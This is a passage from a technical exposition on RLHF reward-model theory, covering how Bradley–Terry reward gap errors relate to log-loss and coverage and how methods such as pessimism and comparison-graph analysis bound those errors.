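Since 1/σ′(B) = 2 + e^B + e^(−B), the factor grows like 2e^B, whereas the first route's factor grows like e^(2B)/2.

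| Largest gap B | Factor from the exact identity | Factor through the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 19 | 45 |
| 3 | 44 | 245 |
| 5 | 301 | 11,300 |
| 10 | 44,000 | 243 million |

The first route gives such a loose bound because Pinsker's inequality depends only on the size of the difference between two probabilities. For a difference of one percentage point, it guarantees that expected log-loss rises by at least 0.0002 nats. Predicting 51% when the true probability is 50% raises expected log-loss by about that much, but predicting 99% when the true probability is 98% raises it by 0.0039 nats, about 20 times as much.

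An excess log-loss of 0.005 nats, which allows label accuracy to be up to ten percentage points below the noise ceiling, limits the root mean square gap error to 0.23 at B = 1 and 1.2 at B = 5. At B = 10 the limit is 14.8, which is almost useless because the error cannot exceed 20 anyway. Errors close to the B = 5 limit are possible. If every true gap is 5 and every fitted gap is 3.98, the excess is 0.005 nats and the gap error is 1.02.

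A few pairs with large reward gaps need not weaken the bound for the rest. Excess log-loss is never negative on any pair, so the pairs whose true and learned gaps are both at most 2 in absolute value contribute at most about 19 times the total excess to the squared gap error, whatever happens on the others. How much this helps depends on how common large gaps are. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, about 1.2% of them exceed 5 in absolute value, compared with about 11% if the variance is 10.

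### Why large gaps are hard to measure

The table shows the excess log-loss from a gap error of 3 at several true gaps.

| True gap | Excess if the fitted gap is 3 too high | Excess if it is 3 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.039 |

When the true gap is 0 and the fitted gap is 3, the model predicts that y wins 95% of the time, but y wins only half the time. When the true gap is 6 and the fitted gap is 9, the worse response should win once in about 400 comparisons, but the model predicts once in about 8,100. To favour the true gap by 100 to 1, the labels must supply log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence. This takes about 5 comparisons in the first case and about 900 in the second, so a few hundred comparisons would usually be too few to distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 9.

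Underestimating a large gap increases log-loss more than overestimating it by the same amount, because the model then assigns too much probability to upsets that rarely happen. A large overestimate can therefore add little loss. If the true gap is 6, a fitted gap of 20 adds only 0.032 nats. The conversion must therefore limit the fitted gaps as well as the true ones. Once a network matches every training label, increasing its fitted gaps reduces the training loss further.

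Any method that estimates the gap from labels has this difficulty, not just log-loss. A single label carries Fisher information σ′(g) about a gap g, so with a large number n of labels on one pair, the variance of the best possible estimate is about 1/(nσ′(g)). For a gap of 1 that is 5.1/n, and for a gap of 10 it is 22,028/n. Sriraman and Block cite this calculation when they note that maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model can need a number of samples exponential in the maximum reward. This is one of their reasons for measuring a reward model by its ordering error.

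### Neural reward models

Sun and colleagues prove their convergence theorem, Theorem 6, for a neural network that reads an embedding, a list of d numbers representing a prompt and response. Let s be the product (1 + α)β, where β measures how smoothly the true preference probability depends on the embeddings and α comes from a further regularity condition. For large n, the capped excess log-loss is at most

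constant × cap × L × log²(n) × n^(−s/(s + d)),

where L is the number of layers.

The rate depends heavily on d. With s = 4, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons when d = 10, and 2^1025 times as many for an embedding of d = 4,096 numbers. The theorem therefore does not explain why a neural reward model works after training on tens of thousands of comparisons. Presumably real preferences depend on far fewer than d directions in the embedding, or have some other structure that the theorem does not use.

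Corollary 7 turns this into a statement about rewards. Over a large part of the embedding space, and up to a constant,

|ĝ − g| ≤ (√p + √q) / (p̃(1 − p̃)) × √L × log(n) × n^(−s/(2(s + d))),

where p̃ lies between p and q. The denominator is the slope of the sigmoid at some gap between the true and fitted ones, so this is the route through the probabilities again, applied to individual pairs. At gaps near 5, the fraction is about 300 if p is the probability that the better response wins. The same argument works for the probability that the worse response wins, and then the fraction is only about 25, because the numerator is small too. Squaring the second version gives growth like e^B, as in the exact identity.

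Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward, so that the logit does not diverge. This is in tension with their case for comparing responses across prompts, because labels provide less information about the size of a reward gap as it widens beyond some point.

Labels on very close pairs also give little information about the reward's scale. Suppose the fitted reward is the true reward times an unknown scale c. Near c = 1, the information that one label gives about c is g²σ′(g), where g is the true reward gap. It is zero when the responses are equally good and peaks at 0.44 for a gap of about 2.4, where annotators pick the better response about 92% of the time. At a gap of 10, it drops to 0.0045.

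### The exponential factor in reinforcement learning

In online RLHF, the developer repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, collects labels on them and updates the policy. Theorists measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over all rounds relative to the best policy. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard regret bound grows exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward gap. The standard proof bounds regret by the errors in the fitted reward on the policy's own responses. Labels directly limit only the errors in preference probabilities, so to bound the reward errors, the proof divides by the slope of the sigmoid at R_max.

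The factor applies when someone wants to estimate a large gap and has labels only on that pair. But a gap can also be measured in steps. If two responses differ in reward by 10 and four others are spaced evenly between them, each of the five neighbouring pairs has a gap of 2. Dividing T labels equally among these pairs and adding the estimated gaps gives a total variance of about 238/T, compared with 22,028/T when all T labels are on the original pair. The intermediate responses therefore reduce the number of labels needed for a given variance by a factor of about 90.

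Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential is a real limitation of earlier algorithms, caused by poor choices of which responses to compare. Several of those algorithms compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy or another policy that may be much weaker. Once the current policy is clearly better, its responses win nearly every time, and the labels no longer show which of them are best. For example, if the best response has reward 10 and the current policy's response has reward 8, they win 99.995% and 99.966% of the time against an opponent with reward 0, but 92.4% and 62.2% of the time against one with reward 7.5. The difference in win probability is about a thousand times larger with the stronger opponent.

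### Choosing a better opponent

Chen and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. Let y* be the best response to a prompt and y′ the opponent. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

If the opponent is good enough, a policy that wins almost as often as the best policy also has almost as much reward, and the factor relating its shortfall in reward to its shortfall in win rate is linear in R_max. A weak reference policy is not a good enough opponent to start with, so the SE-POPO algorithm improves the opponent in stages. In each stage, it keeps the opponent fixed and learns a policy that beats it nearly as often as the best policy would. While the opponent is far from the best, the best policy would beat it almost always, so the learned policy must win well over half the time and have a reward higher than the opponent's by at least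 a constant amount. The learned policy then becomes the next opponent. About R_max stages are enough.

The resulting theorem guarantees a policy within ε of the best after roughly

d × R_max⁷ × log(number of candidate rewards / δ) / ε²

samples, where d is now the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities. This answers a question that Xie and colleagues had left open in 2024, whether any algorithm could avoid the exponential. The seventh power is still very large, though. Leaving out constants, R_max⁷ is greater than e^(R_max) until R_max is about 21, where the worse response would win less than once in a billion comparisons. The theorem shows that the exponential is avoidable, but it does not by itself promise savings at realistic reward ranges.

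Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using preferences from another reward model. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%. XPO, an earlier algorithm with an exploration bonus, had 73.0%, and iterative DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, had 72.4%. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, their length-controlled scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, respectively. Chen and colleagues did not vary the reward range, so they did not test whether SE-POPO's advantage grows with it.

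A separate experiment bears more directly on the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO in two ways, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one from the initial policy. After the second round, the win rates against the initial model were almost equal, at 86.95% and 86.83%, but the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After the third round, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. The researchers report that the reward distribution hardly changed between these rounds when the initial policy supplied one response. This fits their explanation, though changing the opponent also changes which responses the policy trains on.

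### Later results

Much of the later work is on dueling bandits, a simplified setting in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins. Papers on this setting use κ for the inverse slope at the largest true gap. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that κ can exceed 22,028, although the inverse slope is only about 4 when two options are nearly equal. For rewards learned by a neural network, Verma and colleagues gave a regret bound proportional to κ√T after T rounds. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) improves this to √(κT), so when κ = 22,028, the factor multiplying √T falls from 22,028 to about 148.

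Two papers from September 2026 go further and remove κ from the part of the regret that grows like √T. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first picks the option with the highest fitted reward. It then picks an opponent that also has a high fitted reward or whose gap to the first option is still uncertain. This rule ensures that if the gap errors on the chosen pair are small, both options are close to the best and therefore close to each other. The sigmoid's slope is then near 1/4, so the labels are informative. Rounds with large gap errors can still involve a very flat part of the sigmoid, but the proof limits the number of such rounds.

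Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both options together, maximising the sum of their fitted rewards plus the uncertainty about the gap between them. For linear rewards with d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two regret bounds are

- d√(BT) + κ²d²B² for Zhang and colleagues, where B is half the largest possible gap,
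- 2d√T + κd³ for Ben Yahmed and colleagues.

The leading terms contain no exponential, and the second matches the known lower bound in d and T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward. This conclusion applies to very long runs, because with ten features and gaps of up to 10, the term with κ remains larger until about 10¹² rounds in their bound and about 3 × 10²¹ in Zhang and colleagues'. The algorithm may do much better than its bound. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, it had lower regret than most competitors, including every one whose guarantee depends on κ.

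These algorithms avoid the exponential factor by learning which responses are good, without necessarily measuring the gap between a good response and a bad one. They also need to choose the comparisons. A developer who trains a reward model on a finished dataset cannot choose them, so the factor 2/σ′(B) still applies to the reward gaps in that dataset. Even accurate gaps on these pairs would not determine the rewards of responses that the comparisons rarely cover.

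Wu and colleagues study a greedy algorithm that fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward, with no bonus for exploration. Because of the divergence penalty, that policy makes each response between e^(−η) and e^η times as likely as the reference policy does, where η is 1/λ. Every response that the reference policy can produce can therefore still be drawn, and regret grows only with log T. However, Wu and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the inverse slope is at most 5.1 and the best response beats the worst at most 73.1% of the time. Their result therefore doesn't show that greedy sampling removes the exponential when reward gaps are large. Their algorithm also draws one response in each pair from the reference policy, a practice that Chen and colleagues criticise, but this does little harm when the gaps are so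 small.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove another term from these bounds, the eluder dimension, which measures how hard a class of functions is to explore. They still assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their bound for directly observed rewards contains a factor of ηe^(2η). That exponential comes from a weak divergence penalty and would be there even without the sigmoid. Neither paper addresses whether greedy sampling remains efficient when some responses win 99.9% of their comparisons.

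## Reward errors on responses the data rarely covers

A reward model can have nearly the lowest possible log-loss and still give a badly wrong reward to a response that annotators seldom compared. Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 0, 1 and −1. Annotators compare a with b 99.9% of the time and b with c the other 0.1%. A fitted model gets the rewards of a and b exactly right but gives c a reward of 3, which is 2 above b's reward instead of 2 below it.

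| Measure | True reward | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.582 | 0.584 |
| Label accuracy | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Order accuracy | 100% | 99.9% |
| Root-mean-square gap error on the data | 0 | 0.13 |
| Size of the gap error on b against c | 0 | 4 |

A developer who picks the response with the highest fitted reward gets c, the worst of the three.

An ordinary test would miss this error. A held-out set of 3,000 pairs contains about three with c, and about one such set in twenty contains none. The model's label accuracy is 0.08 points below the ceiling, but the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The test set would need about 1.4 million pairs before the shortfall reached two standard errors. The error adds 1.52 nats per comparison to the log-loss on pairs with c, but only about 0.0015 nats to the average, because those pairs make up one in a thousand. A developer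 who knew to check the pairs with c separately would detect the error much more easily, since three labels from those pairs provide on average 4.6 nats of evidence for the true reward over the fitted one, or odds of about 100 to 1.

The risk that training produces such an error depends more on the number of comparisons involving c than on their share of the data. In 100,000 comparisons, about 100 involve c. If the model can set c's reward freely, that is enough to estimate it to within about 0.3. In 1,000 comparisons, about one involves c, and c has a 12% chance of winning it. If c wins its only comparison, raising its reward always lowers the training loss, so only a limit on the rewards stops that reward from growing. A real dataset contains many kinds of unusual response, and some will have one label or none.

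### Moving an error bound to other pairs

Let D be the comparison distribution and Q the distribution of pairs on which the developer will use the model. Let C be the largest value of Q/D, the number of times more common a pair is under Q than under D. Then

squared gap error on Q = E_D[ (Q/D) · (ĝ − g)² ] ≤ C × squared gap error on D.

If Q consists only of b against c, then C = 1/0.001 = 1,000. The squared gap error on the data is 0.016, and 0.016 × 1,000 = 16 = 4², so the bound is exact. It is exact because all the error falls on the pair with the largest ratio. No better bound is possible without some assumption about how the rewards of different responses are related. (A developer who starts from the excess log-loss also pays the sigmoid factor, which is 19 for gaps of up to 2, and gets a bound of 29 instead of 16.)

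The same inequality holds for excess log-loss and for ordering error. In this example, the ordering error is 0.1% on the data and 100% on Q, which the inequality allows.

The ratio is sometimes moderate. Suppose both responses in each training pair are independent draws from the reference policy, and each test pair sets a best-of-N response against a draw from that policy. Then C is at most N, because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the reference policy does. But if Q includes a pair that annotators never compare, C is infinite. In the example, including a against c makes C infinite, even though the reward gap between them follows from the gaps for the other two pairs. The density ratio also does not depend on the content of the responses. If c were b with one word changed, comparisons of a and b would be informative about c, but C would still be 1,000.

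### Linear rewards and the data-dependent norm

A bound can take similarity into account if the reward is a simple function of known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. In a language model, φ could be the internal state that the final linear layer reads. For comparison i, let z_i be the difference between the features of the two responses, so the reward gap is θ · z_i. The data covariance is the matrix

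Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ z_i z_iᵀ.

The data-dependent norm of a parameter error u = θ̂ − θ is the square root of

uᵀ Σ u = (1/n) Σᵢ (u · z_i)².

Since u · z_i is the gap error on comparison i, the squared norm is just the squared gap error on the training comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

norm of the error ≤ constant × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + ρB² ).

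Here ρ > 0 is a small number added to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible, and B is the maximum length allowed for θ. If L is the maximum length of a feature vector, no gap exceeds 2LB, and γ is the slope of the sigmoid at that gap. The printed lemma has LB instead of 2LB, but its proof requires 2LB. The factor of 2 matters because doubling the gap from 2.5 to 5 raises 1/γ² from about 200 to about 22,600.

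The proof compares the curvature of the log-loss with the noise in its slope. Near the true parameter, the training loss has curvature of at least γ in the data-dependent norm. The slope at the true parameter would be zero if the labels matched their expected frequencies exactly. With n random labels, it is a sum of n independent errors, and its size in the matching inverse norm is about √(d/n). The distance from the estimate to the true parameter is therefore at most about the size of the slope divided by the curvature, or √(d/n)/γ.

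Nothing in the bound depends on how evenly the comparisons are spread. The norm gives little weight to a direction in which the training pairs hardly differ, so a large parameter error in that direction barely counts. To find the error on a particular pair, let v be the difference between its two feature vectors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(gap error on the pair)² ≤ (vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) × squared gap error on the data.

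The factor vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v is large when the training pairs vary little in the direction of v.

If a, b and c have unrelated rewards, the factor for b against c is 1,000, the same as the density ratio. For a against c it is 1,001, whereas the density ratio was infinite. If instead one feature determines the reward, with values 0, 1 and −1 for a, b and c, the factor for b against c falls to about 4, because the feature difference is twice as large as for a and b. An error of 4 on b against c would then require an error of 2 on a against b, which would clearly raise the log-loss. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the lower factor comes entirely from the assumption about the reward, and the bound does not hold if that assumption is false.

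Zhu and colleagues point out that a developer who can choose which pair to label next could pick the one with the largest vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v. In the example, that pair always includes c.

### Pessimism

With a finished dataset, a developer can't label more pairs but can avoid responses whose rewards are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic estimator that scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. For a single prompt, choose a reference response and let v be the feature difference between y and that reference. The score of y is

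fitted gap to the reference − radius × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where the radius is the bound on the error in the data-dependent norm. Online algorithms often do the opposite and add uncertainty to the score, because they can collect labels on whatever they try.

In the example, b is the reference and the radius is 0.126, the model's actual error on the data. Then b scores 0, a scores −1 − 0.13 = −1.13, and c scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the pessimistic choice is b.

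The reference response is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them helps estimate the weight of the second feature but not the first, so the gap between their rewards can be estimated while the reward of either response alone remains completely uncertain. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

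Their main theorem bounds how much true reward the pessimistic policy loses relative to the best policy. If the radius is valid, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic score, so its true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic score. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy, or

loss ≤ 2 × radius × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), with v taken for the best policy.

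The data must cover the responses of the best policy but need not cover every bad response that the reward model might overrate. A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses to one prompt, where the true weights of the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
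|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| y₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| y₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

Annotators compare y₁ with y₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and y₂ with y₃ in the last. In that one comparison, y₂ wins 26.9% of the time although it is worse. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight positive, which lifts y₁ and y₂ above the other two, and the greedy policy loses at least 1. Further comparisons of y₁ with y₂ do not help, because the first feature cancels in them. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.269 however large n becomes. (The theorem states a lower bound of 0.1.)

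The pessimistic policy succeeds because low rewards for y₁ and y₂ remain consistent with a single upset. Their pessimistic scores stay below their true rewards whenever the radius is valid, while the score of y₄ approaches 0.1 as n grows. The policy's loss is at most of order log(1/δ)/√n. No annotator saw y₄, and the data covers it only because the linear model makes the gap between y₄ and y₃ equal to the gap between y₁ and y₂. If that assumption failed in a language model, the data would still appear to cover the response well.

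Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) across all problems where √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) is at most Λ, once n is large enough. Pessimism matches this rate in d, n and Λ, though not in its dependence on the sigmoid. They know of no direct way to run the algorithm with neural networks, because the set of plausible rewards has no simple form. They suggest that keeping the policy close to the original is a rough substitute, because it discourages responses the data does not cover.

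### Comparison graphs

If each response has its own unrelated reward, the covariance matrix describes a graph. The responses are its nodes, and an edge joins two responses that annotators compare, with a weight equal to the share of comparisons between them. The matrix Σ is then the graph's Laplacian. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, since adding a constant to every reward changes no gap. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is positive only if the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight λ.)

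Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove two bounds for d items, leaving the sigmoid factors in the constants:

- squared error in the data-dependent norm is at most of order d/n, for any connected graph,
- the sum of squared errors in the individual rewards is at most of order d/(λ₂n), once the rewards are centred to average zero.

A matching lower bound shows that the first rate is the best possible. This rate applies to predicting the outcomes of more comparisons like those in the data. If every reward needs to be accurate, the second rate applies, which has an extra factor of 1/λ₂.

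In the example, λ₂ is 0.0015. The squared centred reward errors sum to 10.67, which matches the squared gap error of 0.016 divided by λ₂, so this example is very nearly the worst case for its graph. With the same number of labels, splitting the comparisons equally between the two pairs would raise λ₂ to 0.5 and reduce the second bound by a factor of about 333. Splitting them equally among all three possible pairs would raise λ₂ to 1 and reduce the bound by a factor of about 667.

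However, λ₂ is a single number for the whole graph, while the error differs from pair to pair. Suppose annotators compare responses thoroughly within each of two groups, but only ten comparisons link the groups, all between the same two responses. The estimated reward gaps within each group are accurate, but any gap across the groups has a standard error of at least about 0.63, and more if the two linking responses are not equally good.

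For a single pair of responses, the right quantity is the effective resistance between them, a measure from electrical circuits. It is the resistance one would measure between the two responses if every comparison in the data were a one-ohm resistor joining the responses compared, and it equals vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v divided by the number of comparisons. Repeating a comparison lowers the resistance because it adds a resistor in parallel, while a long chain of comparisons has a high resistance because its resistors are in series. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) showed that when each compared pair has many comparisons, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the comparison graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

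A result from October 2026 gives a bound for every pair at once. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that for m items whose true rewards stay within a bounded range, the gap error on a pair is at most of order

√(resistance between the two × log m) + (log m)² / λ₂,

where λ₂ now comes from the graph weighted by numbers of comparisons rather than shares. The bound holds with high probability if λ₂ is much larger than (log m)². Earlier results needed the graph to be fairly balanced or to satisfy conditions that were hard to check. The second term still depends on the whole graph, so a badly connected region elsewhere can spoil the guarantee for a well-measured pair.

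Han and colleagues show that if each pair of m items is included in the comparisons at random with probability at least p, all the gaps become accurate once m × p is much larger than (log m)². For 10,000 responses, (log m)² is about 85, so each response would need comparisons with well over 85 others. In preference data for language models, however, most responses appear in only one comparison. The graph is therefore largely a collection of separate pairs, λ₂ is zero, and the resistance between most responses to the same prompt is infinite. As a result, bounds that treat responses as unrelated items guarantee nothing about most gaps.

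### Connectivity for general reward functions

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea to any class H of candidate reward functions. They define connectivity as the smallest value, over all pairs f and g in H, of

E_D[ (gap under f − gap under g)² ] / Var_Q(f − g).

The numerator measures how much the two candidates disagree on the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of f − g over a prompt's responses under a test distribution Q, averaged over prompts. If connectivity is low, some pair of candidates nearly agrees on the training comparisons but differs greatly on the test responses. For m unrelated items and a uniform test distribution, connectivity equals m × λ₂, which is 0.0045 in the example. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ after rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction under Q.

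If f is the fitted reward and g the true one, the definition immediately gives

squared gap error on Q ≤ (2 / connectivity) × squared gap error on the data,

where Q here supplies two independent responses to the same prompt, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

Their Theorem 6.7 adds a bound on the training side. If H contains the true reward and every reward in H is at most B in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

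squared gap error on Q ≤ constant / (connectivity × σ′(2B)) × [ complexity of H + M √(log(2/δ)/n) ],

where M = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The complexity term is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well gaps from H can fit random labels on the n training pairs. The proof uses connectivity to move from test pairs to training pairs, the curvature of the log-loss to replace gap error with excess log-loss, and a standard argument to bound the excess log-loss.

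The theorem is more useful for showing what affects the error than for calculating it. The constants in the proof give a rough bound on the squared gap error when B = 1, δ = 5% and the connectivity is 2, its value when the training pairs are independent draws from the test distribution. Even with a complexity term of zero, the bound is 5.9 for 100,000 comparisons, compared with a maximum possible error of 16. For 10,000 comparisons it is 18.7, which is above that maximum and therefore uninformative. The bound also falls as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n rate in Zhu and colleagues' bound on squared error.

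Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew the true reward. They drew 16 random vectors to serve as both prompts and responses, and defined the reward as the similarity between a small neural network's output for the prompt and its output for the response. They trained a network of the same design on comparisons. To vary connectivity, they drew rejected responses with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is the true reward. A large negative α produces mostly easy rejected responses, and a large positive α produces mostly hard ones. They adjusted the preferred responses so that the Bradley–Terry reward stayed the same.

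| α | Estimated connectivity | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0.033 | 96% |
| −4 | 0.957 | 7% |
| −0.5 | 3.967 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 3.280 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.489 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.006 | 44% |

Accuracy on uniformly drawn pairs was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. The low connectivity estimates vary a lot between runs. Pukdee and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the two candidates with the lowest ratio, and a search that stops early overestimates that ratio. The true connectivity may therefore be lower than the table shows.

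Choosing the distribution of rejected responses to maximise connectivity increased connectivity at every scale of the true reward, but it improved accuracy only when the reward gaps were large. When the gaps were small, the main obstacle was label noise, which better coverage could not remove.

### Connectivity in real preference data

The same researchers computed connectivity for four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP consists of replies to Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback contains general instructions. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward layer on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model using 10,000 pairs. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from a strong reward model. The figures are averages over five runs.

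| Training data | Size of learned gaps | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity have the lowest accuracy, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, while SHP has the highest connectivity but only the second-highest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's top accuracy to its larger learned gaps. This explanation is weak, since a model can double its learned gaps without ranking any pair differently. The theory's margin term concerns the true gaps on the test pairs, which are the same in all four rows. A simpler explanation is that it helps to train on data similar to the test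 data, but four datasets are too few to separate this effect from that of connectivity.

The values are also odd. In this experiment the researchers divide by the squared gap difference on the test pairs, so connectivity should be exactly 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to itself is about 0.0009. Sampling noise probably explains part of this. The linear layer reads 4,096 features, and with 10,000 pairs some combination of them will vary unusually little by chance. But if the features were roughly normal and the test covariance known exactly, this would lower the value only to about 0.13. Noise in the test covariance or very uneven features might account for the rest. The values can help compare datasets, but a developer shouldn't put them into the theorem as though they measured coverage alone.

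*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of compared responses matters. Each training pair in its experiments compares the best of four responses with a random one, and the researchers vary the pool of responses these are drawn from. For safety tasks, keeping more mediocre responses gave better results, which the paper attributes to the extra comparisons between harmful and acceptable outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the generated responses clustered around a reward score of 25. In the test pairs, the chosen responses also averaged about 25, but the rejected ones averaged only about 15. The paper concludes that comparing strong answers with very strong ones was less useful on GSM8K than comparing correct answers with plausible wrong ones.

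### Why a network may do better than its worst case

Connectivity depends on the worst pair of reward functions in the class, and training may never produce anything like either of them. A large network can represent two functions that agree on every training pair but differ greatly elsewhere, so its connectivity may be zero. Enlarging the class can lower connectivity but never raise it, which is why Pukdee and colleagues suggest using the linear value as an optimistic proxy for a full network. Even the linear values in the table would multiply the error bound by more than 1,000 for UltraFeedback and nearly 12,000 for PKU-SafeRLHF, yet these models ranked 82% and 75% of the test pairs correctly, respectively.

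For a particular model, the relevant quantity is the same ratio computed for its actual error, the fitted reward minus the true reward. Pretraining and the training procedure may favour errors that are no larger on new responses than on the data, but neither the worst-case ratio nor a low held-out log-loss can show whether they do. Measuring the actual ratio requires labels on the new responses.

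Disagreement between trained models gives partial evidence of reward errors without new labels. If two models differ by 4 on the reward gap between two responses, at least one is wrong by 2 or more. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. For the largest models, accuracy averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on a dialogue task (0.6 points). Yet on both tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been near-ties, where disagreement does little harm, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses significantly lower rewards than the model that chose them did.

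This suggests a practical form of pessimism for neural networks: train several reward models and subtract the standard deviation of their scores from the mean. The models must use the same arbitrary constant for each prompt, because otherwise the standard deviation would also reflect differences in that constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps each pair's rewards centred near zero. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but they did not eliminate the problem, because sometimes all the members overrated the same kind of response. In the example with a, b and c, five models that all scored c 2 above b would show no disagreement, so nothing would be subtracted.

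Another way to avoid the worst case is to require coverage only in directions where responses vary. For linear rewards, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that every response's feature vector splits into a part within the directions covered by the training prompts and a remainder whose length shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is now the number of prompts. Under this assumption, a policy trained on those prompts loses at most order 1/√n in the RLHF objective, up to logarithmic factors, and the rate does not depend on the number of features. Simulations with 24 and 32 features followed this rate.

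Li and colleagues study whether a policy trained on some prompts does well on others. They assume that the true rewards are available during training, with no annotators or label noise, so their result does not bound the error of a learned reward model. Rare directions still weaken the result. The analysis requires that a direction the prompts never cover have almost no effect on any response. A direction the prompts cover only slightly has a small positive eigenvalue, and the constant on the 1/√n rate grows roughly as the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue.

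## Small reward error and correct ordering do not imply each other

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly while its reward gaps are wrong by any amount. It can also get every gap almost exactly right and still misrank a large share of the pairs. Sriraman and Block prove both with short constructions. Small gap errors do guarantee a nearly correct order when few pairs are close in true reward. When many pairs are close, misranking them loses little reward.

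### Perfect order with any gap error

Lemma 2 takes the true reward and multiplies it by a constant c > 1. The better response in each pair still has the higher fitted reward, so the ordering error is zero. But the error on a single response is now (c − 1) × r(y), and the squared error is

(c − 1)² × E[ r(y)² ],

averaged over responses from the reference policy. This grows without limit as c grows.

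Adding a constant to every reward would also raise this squared error, but rescaling also changes the gaps between rewards. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1, tripling the rewards gives a squared gap error of 4, and multiplying them by ten gives 81.

The error in the lemma can be unbounded only if rewards have no cap. With a cap, the error is limited but can still be large, because any strictly increasing function of the true reward keeps the order. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and R, and all the true rewards are close to R/2. A reward model could score the better half of the responses near R and the worse half near 0 while keeping every pair in the right order. Half of all pairs would then have a gap error of about R, so the mean squared gap error would be about R²/2.

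### Tiny gap errors with the wrong order

Lemma 3 goes the other way, using responses that are almost equally good. For one prompt, the reference policy

- returns an excellent response H with probability p, and H has the highest possible reward R,
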